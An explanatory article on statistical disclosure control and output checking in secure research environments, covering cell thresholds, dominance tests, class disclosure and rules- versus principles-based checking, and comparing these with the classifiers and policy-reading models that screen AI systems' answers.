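# What statistical output checking teaches about screening what AI systems reveal

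## What is output checking, and what is its counterpart for AI systems?

Output checking is the review of research results, such as tables, graphs and estimates, before they leave a secure research environment, to see whether they reveal anything about a person or firm. Secure research environments are also called trusted research environments, research data centres or data enclaves. Statistics offices, health services and universities run them so that approved researchers can analyse confidential tax, hospital, school or census records that nobody may take away.

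Output checking is part of statistical disclosure control, the methods statisticians use to publish figures without revealing information about the people behind them. The oldest branch of the field deals with the tables that statistics offices publish themselves. Checking what outside researchers produce is newer. Germany's statistical offices set up their research data centres in 2001, and *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025) describes the checking there as still mostly manual. In all of this work, an office decides how much risk it can tolerate and tries to release as much detail as that allows, since releasing nothing would remove the risk but help nobody.

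Companies that offer AI systems now do something that looks similar. They put filters between a model and its users to hold back answers that contain private details or would help someone do serious harm. How much they could learn from the statisticians depends on how alike the two jobs are, which is hard to judge without examining the older one in detail.

### From the secure environment to publication

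Suppose a researcher is studying health differences between ethnic groups. The data service has approved her project and removed names and addresses from the records. She works at her own desk over a remote connection. In the set-up Hundepool and colleagues describe, this connection transmits only pictures of the screen, so she can look at individual records but can't copy them. She produces the table below, which counts 38 men and which Lowthian and Ritchie (2017) use as an illustration in *Ensuring the confidentiality of statistical outputs from the ADRN*.

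| | Good health | Fair | Bad | Very bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Black | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Asian | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Mixed | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| White | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| Total | 9 | 14 | 11 | 4 | 38 |

She might want this released for a paper, or just to show a supervisor, but she has to keep it to herself until someone clears it. Some services apply this rule very strictly. OpenSAFELY, a platform for analysing English patient records, bars researchers from reading unreleased results aloud or letting anyone look over their shoulder (*Requesting release of research outputs*). Green, Kendal and colleagues (2024), in *Setting up output checking processes*, instead encourage screen sharing within a project team, on the grounds that a colleague who only sees the screen cannot explore the data.

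Then she files a request. At OpenSAFELY, she would have to describe each variable, say how many people the table is based on, list the protections she has already applied, and explain how the table relates to others, because two tables that are harmless separately can be revealing together. The file waits in an airlock, a holding area that only authorised staff can move files out of.

Usually two people check the output at this point. Under OpenSAFELY's *Review process for release requests*, two trained checkers independently mark each output as approved, approved subject to change, or rejected. Green and colleagues would rather have the second checker look only at what the first has approved. This saves time, though they concede that it could make the second checker overconfident. OpenSAFELY aims to respond within five working days, while the Honest Broker Service for health data in Northern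 Ireland allows up to 20 for most final outputs (HBS, 2026).

The table of 38 men would almost certainly be sent back because several cells hold only one or two men, and services generally set a minimum count per cell. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) applies a default minimum of ten, so even a table with four filled cells would need at least 40 men. She would have to merge categories and try again. Many requests fail for more routine reasons. OpenSAFELY attributes about 30% of rejections to counts that researchers failed to round and about 20% to small counts that they failed to remove properly. It attributes roughly another 45% to missing context, missing underlying figures and unsupported file types, mostly because the checker can't assess the output.

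Organisations differ in who makes the final decision to release a result. According to Statistics Canada, only the research data centre's own analyst can release one. ONS support staff clear routine outputs, but the Department for Education's *Statistical Disclosure Control Policy for DfE data* (2026) lets only the department decide on exceptions involving its own data. HDR UK's *SAFE Outputs*, a specification for health data services, requires an appeals process.

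Services also differ in what they check for. ONS officers check that an output fits the project's approved aims and protects confidentiality, according to ADR UK's *New process at the ONS aims to speed up output clearance* (2024). Green and colleagues doubt that the check on aims achieves much. They found two cases of researchers working outside their projects, both on obviously different subjects, and they don't see how a checker could win an argument about a subtler case.

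Once her revised table clears, the researcher can keep it indefinitely and share it within the terms of her project. This has been the ONS rule since 2024, when one level of clearance replaced three. In practice, the checkers now have no further control over the table.

### What the table gives away

*An introduction to Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* (2026), the Government Analysis Function's guidance for British government statisticians, defines disclosure as someone learning from released data something they did not already know about another person or organisation. The literature separates identity disclosure (attaching a name to a record) from attribute disclosure (learning some characteristic of a person).

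The "Other" row of the table allows both. A reader who knows the one man in that category can pick him out and learn from the same row that his health is very bad. Nobody can tell which of the five black men is which, but the table still reveals each man's health, because all five are in fair health. Statisticians call this group or class disclosure. The Asian row allows a worse version, because the one man in good health can work out that the other five are all in bad health.

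Authorities don't quite agree on how far a person's attributes can leak without the person being identified. *Understanding output checking* (Green, Ritchie and Smith, 2020), a report for the EU's statistics office, holds that they generally can't, which is why checkers concentrate on identification. The glossary by Hundepool and colleagues treats attribution as independent of identification. The example of the five black men suggests that the two views are closer than they sound, because a reader has to know that a given man is in the group but doesn't have to find his record.

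It is often hard to tell whether a reader could know that a particular person is counted in a table. Lowthian and Ritchie imagine that a John Smith writes to the local paper and mentions that he took part, as a black man, in the survey behind a table on health. The same numbers could then reveal his health status or not, depending on whom the table covers. If the survey included only five black men, he has probably revealed it. If it included fifteen, and the table covers those in their twenties, people who know him could probably still place him. If the table instead covers the men who supplied usable income figures, it probably discloses nothing, because even Mr Smith can't be sure that the researcher accepted his.

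*What types of disclosures can take place and be managed*, from the Centre for Humanitarian Data, defines inferential disclosure as a release that lets someone estimate a person's characteristics more accurately than before. Statistical disclosure control doesn't aim to prevent this, and it is hard to see how it could. A study that links an occupation to an illness improves everyone's guesses about people in that occupation, including people who never took part, which is more or less the point of the study.

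The terms "residual disclosure" and "residual risk" are easily confused. CRDCN's *Security Requirements in RDCs and Branches* (2021), a document from the Canadian network of research data centres, uses "residual disclosure" for a leak that comes from combining a release with other releases or with outside knowledge. British authors often call this "secondary disclosure". "Residual risk" is a much looser phrase. Green, Ritchie and Smith use it for whatever risk remains once the other precautions are in place, as does Five Safes' *Safe Outputs*.

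### The Five Safes

Those other precautions have a standard description, the Five Safes, which the ONS developed in 2003 for its own secure facility. Ritchie, in *The 'Five Safes'*, attaches a question to each:

- Projects: is this an appropriate use of the data?
- People: will these researchers use it properly?
- Settings: does the facility limit unauthorised use?
- Data: how much could the records themselves disclose?
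- Outputs: do the results disclose anything?

Ritchie uses "safe" to mean a scale, so an arrangement can score badly on one question if it makes up for that on the others. The Five Safes website gives the two extremes. At one, anyone can download a public use file for any purpose, so all the protection has to be in the data. The Government Analysis Function acknowledges that the remaining data may be useful for little beyond teaching. At the other, a secure research environment vets the project, trains the researcher, locks down the computer and checks the results, so it can leave the records highly detailed. That detail makes the research worth doing, but it is also why the results need to be checked.

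Output checking assumes that researchers mean well, but their work still has to be checked, partly because they can make mistakes. Green and colleagues report that researchers can be hard to persuade to protect confidentiality, and that those who try are liable to get it wrong. Some mistakes are very easy to make. Ritchie (2023), in *The SACRO guide to statistical output checking*, gives the example of average earnings in a small village where one resident is a Premier League footballer. His salary makes up most of the average, but nothing about the figure looks odd.

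A friend or colleague may also recognise someone in a published table without trying to, which the Government Analysis Function calls spontaneous recognition.

Careful research can still disclose information about people. Ritchie argues that disclosure often goes with poor statistics, so careful work tends to be safe. This seems right as a general rule, and Lowthian and Ritchie report very few problems over many years of managing research outputs. But Green, Ritchie and Smith point to class disclosure as an exception. A conscientious researcher would want to publish a finding that nobody in some district earns more than €20,000 a year, because it matters for policy, but it also reveals a fact about every person who lives there.

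### Screening an AI system's answers

A deployed AI system, such as a chatbot, also has a point at which output leaves the system. When a user sends a request, the operator's software may first run a filter that can reject it. Otherwise the request goes to the model, along with the conversation so far and the operator's standing instructions, and the model generates an answer a word or part of a word at a time. Developers train models to decline certain requests, so the answer may already be a refusal.

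An output screen is a filter or classifier that determines whether the user may see a model's answer. A simple screen searches for patterns such as card numbers. A more elaborate one is a trained model that scores each answer, and the operator chooses the score above which the user gets a refusal instead. Some screens run while the model is still generating and can stop an answer halfway.

If the operator sets that score too high, harmful answers get through, and if it is too low, the system withholds harmless answers, which are called false refusals. Output checking carries a similar risk. Green and colleagues warn that checkers may have an incentive to over-protect, which deprives the public of useful research.

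In statistics, the closest counterpart to this arrangement is probably remote execution, an older form of data access that Hundepool and colleagues describe. The researcher never sees the data. She sends in a script, and staff check it for unwanted commands, such as one that lists individual records. They then run it, check the results and send them back. A chatbot with input and output filters follows the same sequence.

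The likeness is weaker where people are involved. A public chatbot's operator typically knows little about who is asking or why, so it has little control over two of the Five Safes, projects and people. It does control the setting, as long as the model stays on its own servers. Researchers explain what they want to release and how it relates to what they have released before, while chatbot users don't have to explain anything. Under OpenSAFELY's *Permitted Outputs Policy* (2025), a checker who refuses an output gives reasons and, where appropriate, suggests a fix. This process can take days, whereas an output screen has to work in roughly the time a user will wait for a reply, usually with no human involved. A checker can also ask how many people a figure is based on, but generated text has no such number attached.

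Three situations test the comparison. It applies most literally when a researcher in a secure research environment trains a model on confidential records, perhaps to predict which patients will return to hospital, and asks to take it away. The model is then an output like any other, and somebody has to check it. Green and colleagues caution that it may contain information about individuals in the training data, or allow someone to infer it, and that the risk depends partly on how people will use the model afterwards.

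The other two situations concern a system already in use. In one, an answer may contain private information about a person. The information might come from the model's training data, from a document or database that the operator connected to the model, or from inferences based on clues in the conversation. The statisticians' definition of disclosure already covers the first two sources. The third is closer to inferential disclosure, which they chose not to police.

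The remaining situation is an answer that may contain hazardous information, meaning knowledge that would help someone cause serious harm, such as how to make a weapon. A diagnosis is private because it concerns a particular person, and it does damage once the wrong reader learns it. Instructions for making a nerve agent are not about anyone in particular. They do damage only if a reader acts on them, and the victims may not appear in any dataset. Screeners therefore need to consider whom a reader could recognise from private information and what a reader could do with hazardous information. Some answers require both checks. For example, a home address is private information about the person who lives there, and it is also hazardous if a violent former partner obtains it.

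## How does a checker judge a single output?

Once checkers understand what an output shows, they check that each figure is based on enough records. For totals and averages, they also check whether one or two contributors make up most of the value, and in tables they look for groups whose members all have something in common. They apply two separate tests to statistical models, mostly to confirm that the model isn't a table in another form.

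### How many records are enough?

Textbooks usually set the threshold, the minimum count behind a released figure, at three. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control for Outputs* (Griffiths, Greci and colleagues, 2019) explains why, using the example of an industry of two firms with a combined turnover of £1,000,000. If an office publishes that total, firm A can subtract its own £400,000 and learn that firm B turned over £600,000. If a third firm brings the total to £1,200,000, A can work out only that the other two turned over £800,000 between them. This assumes that no two firms share their figures with each other.

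Ritchie (2022), in *10 is the safest number that there's ever been*, argues that three is the only threshold with a logical basis of this kind. Ten became popular largely because other facilities copied the ONS's Virtual Microdata Laboratory, a secure facility for researchers, which moved from three to ten in 2003. Its staff had run simulations, now lost, which suggested that the danger from differencing (subtracting one table from another) became negligible once the threshold rose above five. Ten left a margin that researchers would still accept. Ritchie knows of no further justification for it, and he has seen trainers defend ten as if it had some special property and lose the argument. Public-sector facilities in the UK now use thresholds from three to thirty.

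Another good reason to set the threshold above three is that a statistic based on only three people can reveal their individual answers. Suppose three people answer a question on a scale of one to five, and a researcher reports a mean of 4.67. Their answers must add up to 14, so two people said five and one said four. Ritchie reports in the SACRO guide that many statistics seem to have this weakness, but that it fades quickly as the number of observations grows. This reason alone doesn't establish that the threshold should be ten.

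Current rules vary. The ONS's default threshold of ten allows justified exceptions, according to the Department for Education's *DfE ONS statistical disclosure control policy*. OpenSAFELY's *Updated disclosure control guidance* (2023) raised the health platform's threshold to seven and also required researchers to round counts. The Australian Bureau of Statistics requires at least ten contributors per cell, according to its *DataLab Safe Researcher Training* (2026).

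New Zealand relies more on random noise. Under Stats NZ's *Microdata output guide* (2020), researchers randomly round every unweighted count to a multiple of three, so a published three could stand for anything from one to five. Stats NZ also suppresses counts below six in census tables it considers sensitive, according to its *Applying confidentiality rules to 2018 census data*. Its *Methodological standard for confidentiality in the 2023 census* largely carries over the 2018 standard and covers outside researchers too. The *Self checking tools training guide* from New Zealand's Social Wellbeing Agency includes code that checks for at least 6 people behind a count and at least 20 behind a sum, presumably because a sum can reveal more.

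Some thresholds are less strict than they look. For most of its social surveys, Stats NZ suppresses population estimates below 1,000. But each respondent represents many people, and if each represents 200, an estimate of 1,000 comes from only five respondents.

A higher threshold is not always safer. Ritchie simulated pairs of tables, suppressed every count below a given threshold, and checked whether the row totals in one table revealed counts suppressed in the other. If the aim was only to hide ones and twos, a higher threshold always helped. But some government departments want to hide every count below their threshold, and by that standard the results were erratic. With 500 records, a threshold of three kept everything hidden in 22% of the simulations, ten in 11%, and thirty in 42%. With 5,000 records, three and ten almost never failed, while thirty failed half the time. A higher threshold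 suppresses more counts, so there are more that other tables could reveal.

Checkers have to count the businesses or households behind a figure as well as the individuals. In an ABS example, a table of full-time mining workers by region includes a figure based on 543 employees, far above any threshold in use, but they all work for the same two businesses. Each business could get a good idea of the other's workforce. The ABS therefore requires at least five businesses or ten households behind a figure, in addition to the minimum of ten individuals.

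### When one firm makes up most of a total

A cell can pass the threshold and still expose a contributor that is much larger than the others. Suppose an office publishes a turnover of £1,000,000 for an industry with twelve firms. The largest firm turned over £900,000, its main rival £80,000, and the other ten £20,000 between them. The rival can subtract its own turnover from the total to get £920,000, about 2% more than the largest firm's true figure.

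Statisticians have two main tests for dominance. Let x₁ be the largest contribution, x₂ the next largest, and so on down to x_N. The p-ratio test passes a cell if

(x₃ + x₄ + … + x_N) / x₁ > p%

Here the left side is 20,000 / 900,000, or about 2.2%. This is also the size of the rival's error, so p is the smallest error the office will accept. Lowthian and Ritchie suggest 5% for data that aren't very sensitive, 15% for moderately sensitive data and 25% for very sensitive data. The cell's 2.2% is below all three levels, so it fails at each of them.

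The other test, the N-K rule, limits the share of the total that the few largest contributors can hold. The top two firms hold 98%, so the cell would fail a 90% limit. The ABS is stricter and allows the largest contributor at most 50% and the two largest together at most 67%.

The p-ratio and N-K tests can disagree. Ritchie gives a set of twenty values that starts with £2,301, £624 and £171 and falls to £4. The values after the top two add up to about 13% of the largest value, so the set passes a p-ratio test at 10%. But the top two make up just over 90% of the total, so the set fails an N-K test at 90%.

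A researcher can often fix dominance by merging categories. In an ABS example on pharmacies, one area fails because a single business has 55% of the turnover, and another because two businesses have 76%. In the combined area, the largest business has 36% and the largest two have 50%, so the merged figure passes. The researcher could also leave out the numbers and rank the areas by turnover.

Ritchie doubts that dominance matters much in practice, and the worked example suggests why. The rival can learn from subtraction only that the largest firm turned over at most £920,000. To know that this limit is close to the true figure, it would also have to know that the other ten firms are tiny. In a small industry it might well know this, but then it probably knows a lot about its main competitor already, as Ritchie says of BP and Shell. He advises checkers not to worry about dominance unless outsiders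 can easily tell who is in the group, the largest contributors are each as big as the rest put together, and people could recognise them. Checkers usually can't see dominance in an average, so the researcher has to supply the underlying figures.

### When everyone in a group is alike

A threshold doesn't prevent class disclosure, because a group whose members all share a characteristic can be very large. Checkers therefore look for empty cells and cells that contain every case in their row or column, and ask whether a reader could learn anything from them.

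An empty cell in a table often discloses nothing. In one of Ritchie's tables, which uses British data from 2002, none of the 2,624 workers aged 16 or 17 earns less than the minimum wage. This looks like a disclosure about all of them, but no minimum wage existed for that age group, so the cell had to be empty. Statisticians call this a structural zero. Ritchie adds the evidential zero, a cell that could contain someone but is unsurprising when empty, such as 16-year-olds with degrees. There, a cell that isn't empty is the worry, because newspapers tend to write about such children and a reader could identify them.

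The ABS uses a fixed limit: no cell may hold more than 90% of its row or column total. This catches groups that are almost uniform, but it can't separate damaging facts from harmless ones. In a training table on occupations and prison, the limit blocks both the damaging finding that 93% of librarians have been incarcerated and the harmless finding that no police officer has.

The highest and lowest values in a dataset are class disclosures, because they reveal something about everyone in it. If the top wage is £59.93 an hour, nobody in the data earns more. The ABS treats maximums and minimums as generally unsafe. Ritchie would let a human checker release uninformative ones, such as a lowest wage that equals the legal minimum. He also warns that being in a dataset can itself be the secret, as in a survey of swingers.

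### When a model is really a table

A regression estimates how an outcome, such as income, varies with characteristics such as age and education. Each coefficient depends on all the records, so readers normally can't work back to any one person. That protection fails if the model has almost as many coefficients as records. The residual degrees of freedom are roughly the number of records minus the number of coefficients. With twelve people and twelve coefficients, there are zero residual degrees of freedom and the model fits every person's income exactly, so anyone who knew a person's other characteristics could calculate that person's income.

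Ten is a common minimum. The ABS and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW) both use it, the latter in its *Output clearance request briefing*. They also cap R-squared, the share of the variation in the outcome that the model explains, because a model that predicts very well could reveal someone's value to a reader who knows the inputs. The AIHW's limit is 0.8. The ABS warned about values above 0.8 in *DataLab Safe Researcher Virtual Training*, the 2022 edition of its *DataLab Safe Researcher Training*, but now sets its limit at 0.9. Ritchie's checks for regressions include no such cap, so the exact figure looks like another convention.

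Saturation is easier to miss. A model is saturated if all its explanatory variables are categories and it includes every combination of them. Take a regression of wages on two yes-or-no variables and their combination:

wage = a + b × male + c × white + d × (male and white)

The four coefficients add up to the average wage of each group. In an example that Ritchie takes from an exam for output checkers, they give these averages:

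| Group | Coefficients | Average wage |
|---|---|---|
| Not white, not male | a | 11.12 |
| Not white, male | a + b | 8.24 |
| White, not male | a + c | 11.13 |
| White, male | a + b + c + d | 8.14 |

If the data included only one man who wasn't white, the second row would be his wage. The checker therefore has to treat the regression as a table, ask how many people are in each group, and apply the threshold and dominance tests. The ABS also lets the researcher withhold *a*, which all four averages include. If she adds a continuous variable, such as age, the model is no longer saturated.

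The vast majority of exam candidates failed to notice the problem. Ritchie isn't very worried, because genuine researchers seldom run saturated models with more than one or two variables, and even then the result exposes someone only if a group is tiny. This suggests that the problem is rare, but gives less assurance that a checker would catch it.

### Safe and unsafe statistics

Ritchie's relaxed view of regressions reflects a more general distinction between safe and unsafe statistics. A statistic is *unsafe* if it carries a real risk of disclosure, so checkers have to examine each instance. It is *safe* if its mathematical form leaves no meaningful risk whatever the data, so checkers can release it with hardly any checking. The distinction doesn't depend on how sensitive the data is, so a regression on HIV records can be safe while a table of shoe sizes is unsafe. Lowthian and Ritchie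 compare the checker to a zookeeper, who should devote more resources to the tiger enclosure (tables) than to the rabbit hutch (regressions).

A determined person could build a dataset in which a safe statistic reveals someone's private information. Ritchie doesn't accept such contrived cases as objections, which is reasonable as long as researchers are honest.

Researchers use too many techniques for anyone to write a separate rule for each. In 2023 Ritchie's team sorted them into "statbarns", or statistical barns. The statistics in a statbarn share a mathematical form, a set of risks and a set of remedies, so a checker who meets an unfamiliar statistic only has to work out which statbarn it belongs to. A pie chart, for instance, belongs with frequency tables. The classification also helps programmers who write checking software. According to the online guide *Quantitative Data*, there were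 14 statbarns as of July 2025, 12 of them fully described.

| Statbarn | Status | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies | Unsafe | Threshold; empty or full cells |
| Means and totals | Unsafe | Threshold; dominance |
| Medians and percentiles | Unsafe, low risk | Enough people on each side |
| Maximums and minimums | Unsafe | Whether the value is informative |
| Odds and risk ratios | Unsafe, low risk | The table of counts behind the ratio |
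| Survival tables | Unsafe, low risk | Numbers at start and end; no calendar dates |
| Regression and correlation coefficients | Safe | Residual degrees of freedom; saturation |
| Hypothesis tests | Safe | Residual degrees of freedom |
| Standard deviation and other measures of shape | Safe | Enough observations; not exactly zero |
| Mode (most common value) | Safe | Not everyone has the same value |
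| Non-linear concentration indices | Safe | More than two observations; index not too near 1 |
| Gini coefficient (inequality) | Safe | More than two observations; below 1 |
| Linked tables | Not yet analysed | Treat as unsafe |
| Clusters | Not yet analysed | Treat as unsafe |

Odds ratios show why the classification depends partly on what else a paper is likely to contain. In one of Ritchie's examples, the odds of a disease are 31.69 times as high for smokers as for non-smokers. The ratio alone discloses nothing, but if the paper also gives the total numbers of smokers, non-smokers, sick people and healthy people, a reader can reconstruct the whole table and find that only seven non-smokers had the disease.

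Some of these judgements are still tentative. In October 2023 the team regarded only one of the six safe classes, regression and correlation coefficients, as confirmed. It had classified the other five partly by extrapolating from better-understood statistics.

### Who has to prove what?

Some outputs fail a test but look harmless, and others pass but make a checker uneasy. Under default-closed release, the checker withholds an output until someone shows that it carries no meaningful risk, while under default-open release, the checker releases it unless someone shows that it does. Both approaches lead to the same decisions in theory, but default-closed release takes longer in practice. Nobody can prove that an output is harmless, so the checker can always raise another objection after the researcher has answered the last one.

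Ritchie wants checkers to start by assuming that there is no risk, then describe a specific chain of events that would lead to a breach, and finally judge how plausible it is. His example is a scatter plot of hourly wages by age, in which one 45-year-old woman earns far more than the others. She might be identified if all the data come from one company and everyone knows that its chief executive earns the most, but the checker can easily find out whether they do. She might also be identified if the paper mentions elsewhere that all the top earners are lawyers, or if she told a friend that she took part and he goes looking for her. Ritchie considers both very unlikely. He would release the plot, even though she might recognise herself, because she already knows what she earns.

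The same plot shows a 19-year-old earning about £70 an hour in 2002. Ritchie admits this could be an actor or a footballer but still thinks identification is very unlikely. That seems less certain, since a teenager with that income may well be famous.

The method's weakness is that a checker can only consider chains of events that someone thinks of. Ritchie's main defence is that research outputs carry very little risk even before checking. People also disagree about what is lost by withholding a table. Ritchie has met data holders who think that any single table in social science has negligible public benefit. On that view, even a remote risk is enough to refuse a table.

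Sometimes the dispute ends up in court. Griffiths and colleagues describe how the UK's Department of Health withheld figures on abortions after 24 weeks because it feared someone could identify the women from the small counts. After a freedom of information request, the High Court ruled in 2011 that the figures were anonymous and that the department should therefore publish them.

Checkers may still want to avoid small counts for the sake of appearances. Ritchie imagines a street poll in Cardiff in which only one person who doesn't speak Welsh supports independence. The table doesn't identify anyone, but a reader might feel sure they know who that person is and say so. Even if the reader were wrong, the claim would be awkward for the organisation that released the table.

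### Sentences with nothing to count

These tests can work on prose that reports a statistic. Ritchie treats a sentence about a sample of 36 men and 7 women as a frequency table, which would fail a threshold of ten because of the number of women. A statement that no men aged 61 to 65 came for treatment is an empty cell. In both cases the researcher can go back to the records and count.

Suppose instead that a chatbot tells a user that people in a certain village tend to be in debt. The model may have drawn on thousands of documents, on one resident's blog post, or on nothing at all. Its operator normally can't list the contributors, so a checker can't compare their number with a threshold, look for the largest one, or test a defined group for class disclosure. Counting documents wouldn't show how many people the output concerns, because a thousand web pages can repeat one person's home address.

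## Should checkers follow fixed rules or use judgement?

Services disagree about what a checker may do when a table cell holds two people and the threshold is three. Under rules-based checking, the table stays inside the secure research environment because the rules allow no exceptions. Under principles-based checking, a trained checker starts from the threshold as a rule of thumb, but may release a table that fails it or withhold one that passes.

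### One table under both systems

Alves and Ritchie, in *Runners, repeaters, strangers and aliens*, use a fictional table of diabetes diagnoses and a genetic marker:

| | Has the marker | Doesn't have it |
|---|---|---|
| Men, diagnosed | 18 | 2 |
| Men, not diagnosed | 72 | 684 |
| Women, diagnosed | 21 | 5 |
| Women, not diagnosed | 64 | 502 |

With a threshold of three, only the two diagnosed men without the marker cause a problem.

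A rules-based checker rejects the table. The researcher could merge men and women, which would put seven people in the smallest cell, but if her paper is about how men and women differ, she loses her result. The rule applies whether or not anyone could recognise the two men, so the checker doesn't have to consider that or know anything about diabetes.

A principles-based checker would also start by rejecting the table. The researcher can then argue that nobody could identify the two men and that her paper needs the figure. If she persuades the checker, the table goes out unchanged. The checker may also decide that even five women are too few if the patients are easy to identify and the data are very sensitive. National Records of Scotland's procedures partly reflect this by setting a higher threshold for outputs from more sensitive data.

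A fixed rule can also let through what it was meant to stop. Suppose the researcher reports that the data include 20 diagnosed men, 90% of whom have the marker. Both figures describe 20 men, so they pass, but any reader can work out that two men don't have it. A rules-based service could add a rule about percentages, and add another whenever somebody finds a new gap.

Ritchie (2011), in *Statistical disclosure detection and control in a research environment*, follows one rule through this process. The rule starts as 17 words requiring at least five observations behind every cell. A ratio such as productivity per employee may not reveal any firm's survey answers, so he exempts data that the researcher has transformed. But growth in turnover per employee is also a transformation, and it could be commercially sensitive, so he adds a condition about confidentiality to the exemption. Published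 company accounts may already reveal much the same thing, so he adds a clause on public sources, and then the word "easily", because some public sources are hard to find. He also has to specify what to count, because the employees in a cell could all work for one company, much like the ABS's mining workers.

The rule now has 47 words, and somebody has to decide what "easily available" means. Ritchie concludes that it has become a guideline. He accepts fixed rules for official statistics, where an office knows in advance which tables it will publish, but researchers transform, combine and subdivide data in ways that nobody could list beforehand.

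### Why a rule of thumb can be stricter

The main argument for principles-based checking is that any fixed threshold means giving up some confidentiality or some research. The service will release some revealing tables if the threshold is low and block harmless, useful ones if it is high.

A rule of thumb only has to protect confidentiality, because researchers can ask for an exception when it blocks something valuable. The service can therefore set a high threshold. Alves and Ritchie report that principles-based systems usually have higher thresholds than rules-based ones, and that ten is common. With a threshold of ten, two cells of the diabetes table would fail instead of one, but most research tables describe large groups and would still pass. Advocates of the principles-based approach can therefore claim that it is both safer and more useful.

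The argument seems right as far as it goes, but it depends on a higher threshold protecting better. It usually does for a single table, but sometimes didn't in Ritchie's simulations of overlapping tables. The argument also depends on researchers being able to get exceptions. If they don't ask, or if nervous checkers always say no, a threshold of ten is a strict fixed rule that blocks more than a threshold of three would. Green and colleagues want services to make clear that they will support their checkers' decisions, presumably because a checker who expects blame for a mistake has little reason to grant exceptions.

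### Asking for an exception

A researcher can ask a principles-based checker to set a rule aside on three conditions:

- the output isn't disclosive;
- the detail is important to her work;
- she rarely asks.

Only the condition about disclosure protects the people in the data, while the others limit the demands on the checker's time. Green, Ritchie and Smith say the rule of thumb becomes a hard rule if the detail isn't important or the researcher asks too often. A checker can therefore refuse a table that would have harmed nobody.

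The researcher decides what is important, which makes sense because she knows what her paper needs. Nobody defines "important" or "rare" exactly, so she and the checker have to agree on what the words mean. This is one reason both need training.

A researcher who wants an exception to the rules has to make the case for it, because she knows the data behind the output better than the checker does. At Statistics Netherlands (CBS), *What guidelines should my output comply with?* requires a researcher whose output breaks the guidelines to explain on the request form why it carries no disclosure risk. She can email for advice beforehand if she describes the output in general terms and leaves out the numbers.

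Sometimes the checker and the researcher find another solution, such as checking the researcher's program code instead of its results. Checkers can also reward researchers who make checking easier. Checkers at the ONS's Virtual Microdata Laboratory cleared the simplest outputs first and told researchers so during training.

### The laboratory's record

Most of the evidence for principles-based checking comes from this laboratory, where the ONS developed it. Over seven years, the laboratory trained more than 800 researchers and asked fewer than five to repeat the training. Nobody kept figures on refusals, but around 5% of requests were believed to be refused.

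The laboratory employed about twenty checkers over the same period, and periodic reviews found slight differences between them but none that changed an outcome. Some researchers thought one checker was more lenient than the rest, but the outputs that checker released were still well within the safety margin. Five checkers, including the lenient one, once independently gave the same opinion on a researcher's output. The checkers maintained this consistency while handling about ten requests every working day at the busiest time.

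This is encouraging but isn't strong evidence. The figures come from advocates of the approach, and Ritchie worked at the ONS. The refusal rate is a belief, and even if it is correct, a low rate could mean that researchers had learned to produce safe outputs, that checkers were lenient, or that researchers didn't submit doubtful outputs. The retraining figure measures how researchers behaved, and none of these figures would include a disclosure that nobody noticed.

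The agreement between five checkers is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the output was. Alves and Ritchie estimate from experience that 80% to 90% of requests are simple enough for a computer to check. Five checkers would probably agree on most of those under any system. A better test would give several checkers the same borderline tables and compare their decisions.

Nobody has compared the two systems on the same requests. Alves and Ritchie acknowledge that this would be difficult, and they point out that no solid evidence shows principles-based checking to be more expensive. The evidence that it is cheaper isn't solid either. They report that around 2008 to 2010 the ONS released more outputs at a lower staff cost than comparable European facilities, but their sources are conversations and presentations. The benefits may also depend heavily on training. When one facility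 failed to train its new staff, its clearance rates and the quality of its work got worse immediately.

### The case for fixed rules

Fixed rules have advantages. Researchers know beforehand what will pass, and any two checkers should make the same decision. Staff need little training, and researchers may need only a handout. Rules also reassure the organisations that supply the data, which tend to know such rules from publishing their own tables. *Next-Generation Capabilities in Trusted Research Environments*, an interview study, accepts that principles-based checking is better for both confidentiality and usefulness, but describes it as hard to standardise, automate and verify. An auditor can easily confirm that every cell in a table held ten people, but it is much harder to confirm that a checker was right to release a cell of two.

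A computer can apply fixed rules without human help. Norway's microdata.no, an online service for analysing official records, decides every request automatically and blocks any output that no rule covers. Its initial threshold for tables is 1,000 observations, which would be intolerable in most research centres. Alves and Ritchie nevertheless report a very positive response from users, who see each decision immediately.

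Most services that describe themselves as rules-based are less strict than this. Alves and Ritchie find that almost all of them let researchers argue informally for an exception, an arrangement they call "rules-based but sometimes…". They concede that this may be the cheapest choice for a service with few requests. But while staff can relax a rule for a researcher who complains, nothing encourages them to block a revealing output that passes the rules. And because any request might turn into an exception, every checker needs the skills to handle one, so the service loses much of the saving that rules were supposed to bring.

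Green and colleagues add that unwritten exceptions can lead to unequal treatment, since nobody has specified who should get one. For example, some services are more flexible with researchers they trust. Principles-based checking can also be unequal, because "important" and "rare" leave room for favouritism, but every researcher is at least told that she may ask for an exception.

An unsystematic 2016 poll of 12 research data centres found that half were mainly rules-based and half mainly principles-based. According to Green, Ritchie and Smith, most European centres claimed to be principles-based by 2020, with France an exception. By 2024, most secure research environments in the UK were also principles-based. Since so many rules-based centres already made exceptions, some of this change may be in what centres call themselves.

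### AI screens with fixed categories and written policies

Developers of output screens face a similar choice. They usually train a classifier on a fixed list of harms. People label many examples as, say, threats or sexual content, and the classifier learns to score new text for each category. Adding a category or moving a boundary generally requires new examples and more training.

The alternative is to give a model a written policy along with the text it has to check. The operator sets out in ordinary language what to allow and what to block, and the model works out which clauses apply and gives a verdict. To change the policy, the operator only has to edit the document. OpenAI released two models designed for this, called gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025.

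A fixed-category classifier resembles rules-based checking in that someone settles the boundaries in advance and the classifier makes no exceptions. But a threshold of ten is a rule that anyone can read and apply, whereas a classifier's boundary is buried in its training, and even its developer can't state it exactly. A model that reads a policy is more like a human checker with Ritchie's 47-word rule, because it has to interpret phrases such as "easily available". Some policies are far longer than that. Meta's content policy runs to more than 26,000 words, by the count of Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*

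They tested both kinds of model on posts people wrote on the social network Bluesky, so the results apply only indirectly to AI answers. Their main measure was F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a system catches most harmful posts and rarely flags harmless ones. On 1,000 random posts, Llama Guard, a specialised safety model trained on predefined harms, scored 0.14, while the general model it was built from scored 0.44. Giving Llama Guard Bluesky's full policy didn't bring it up to that score, apparently because its training made it keep applying its own categories.

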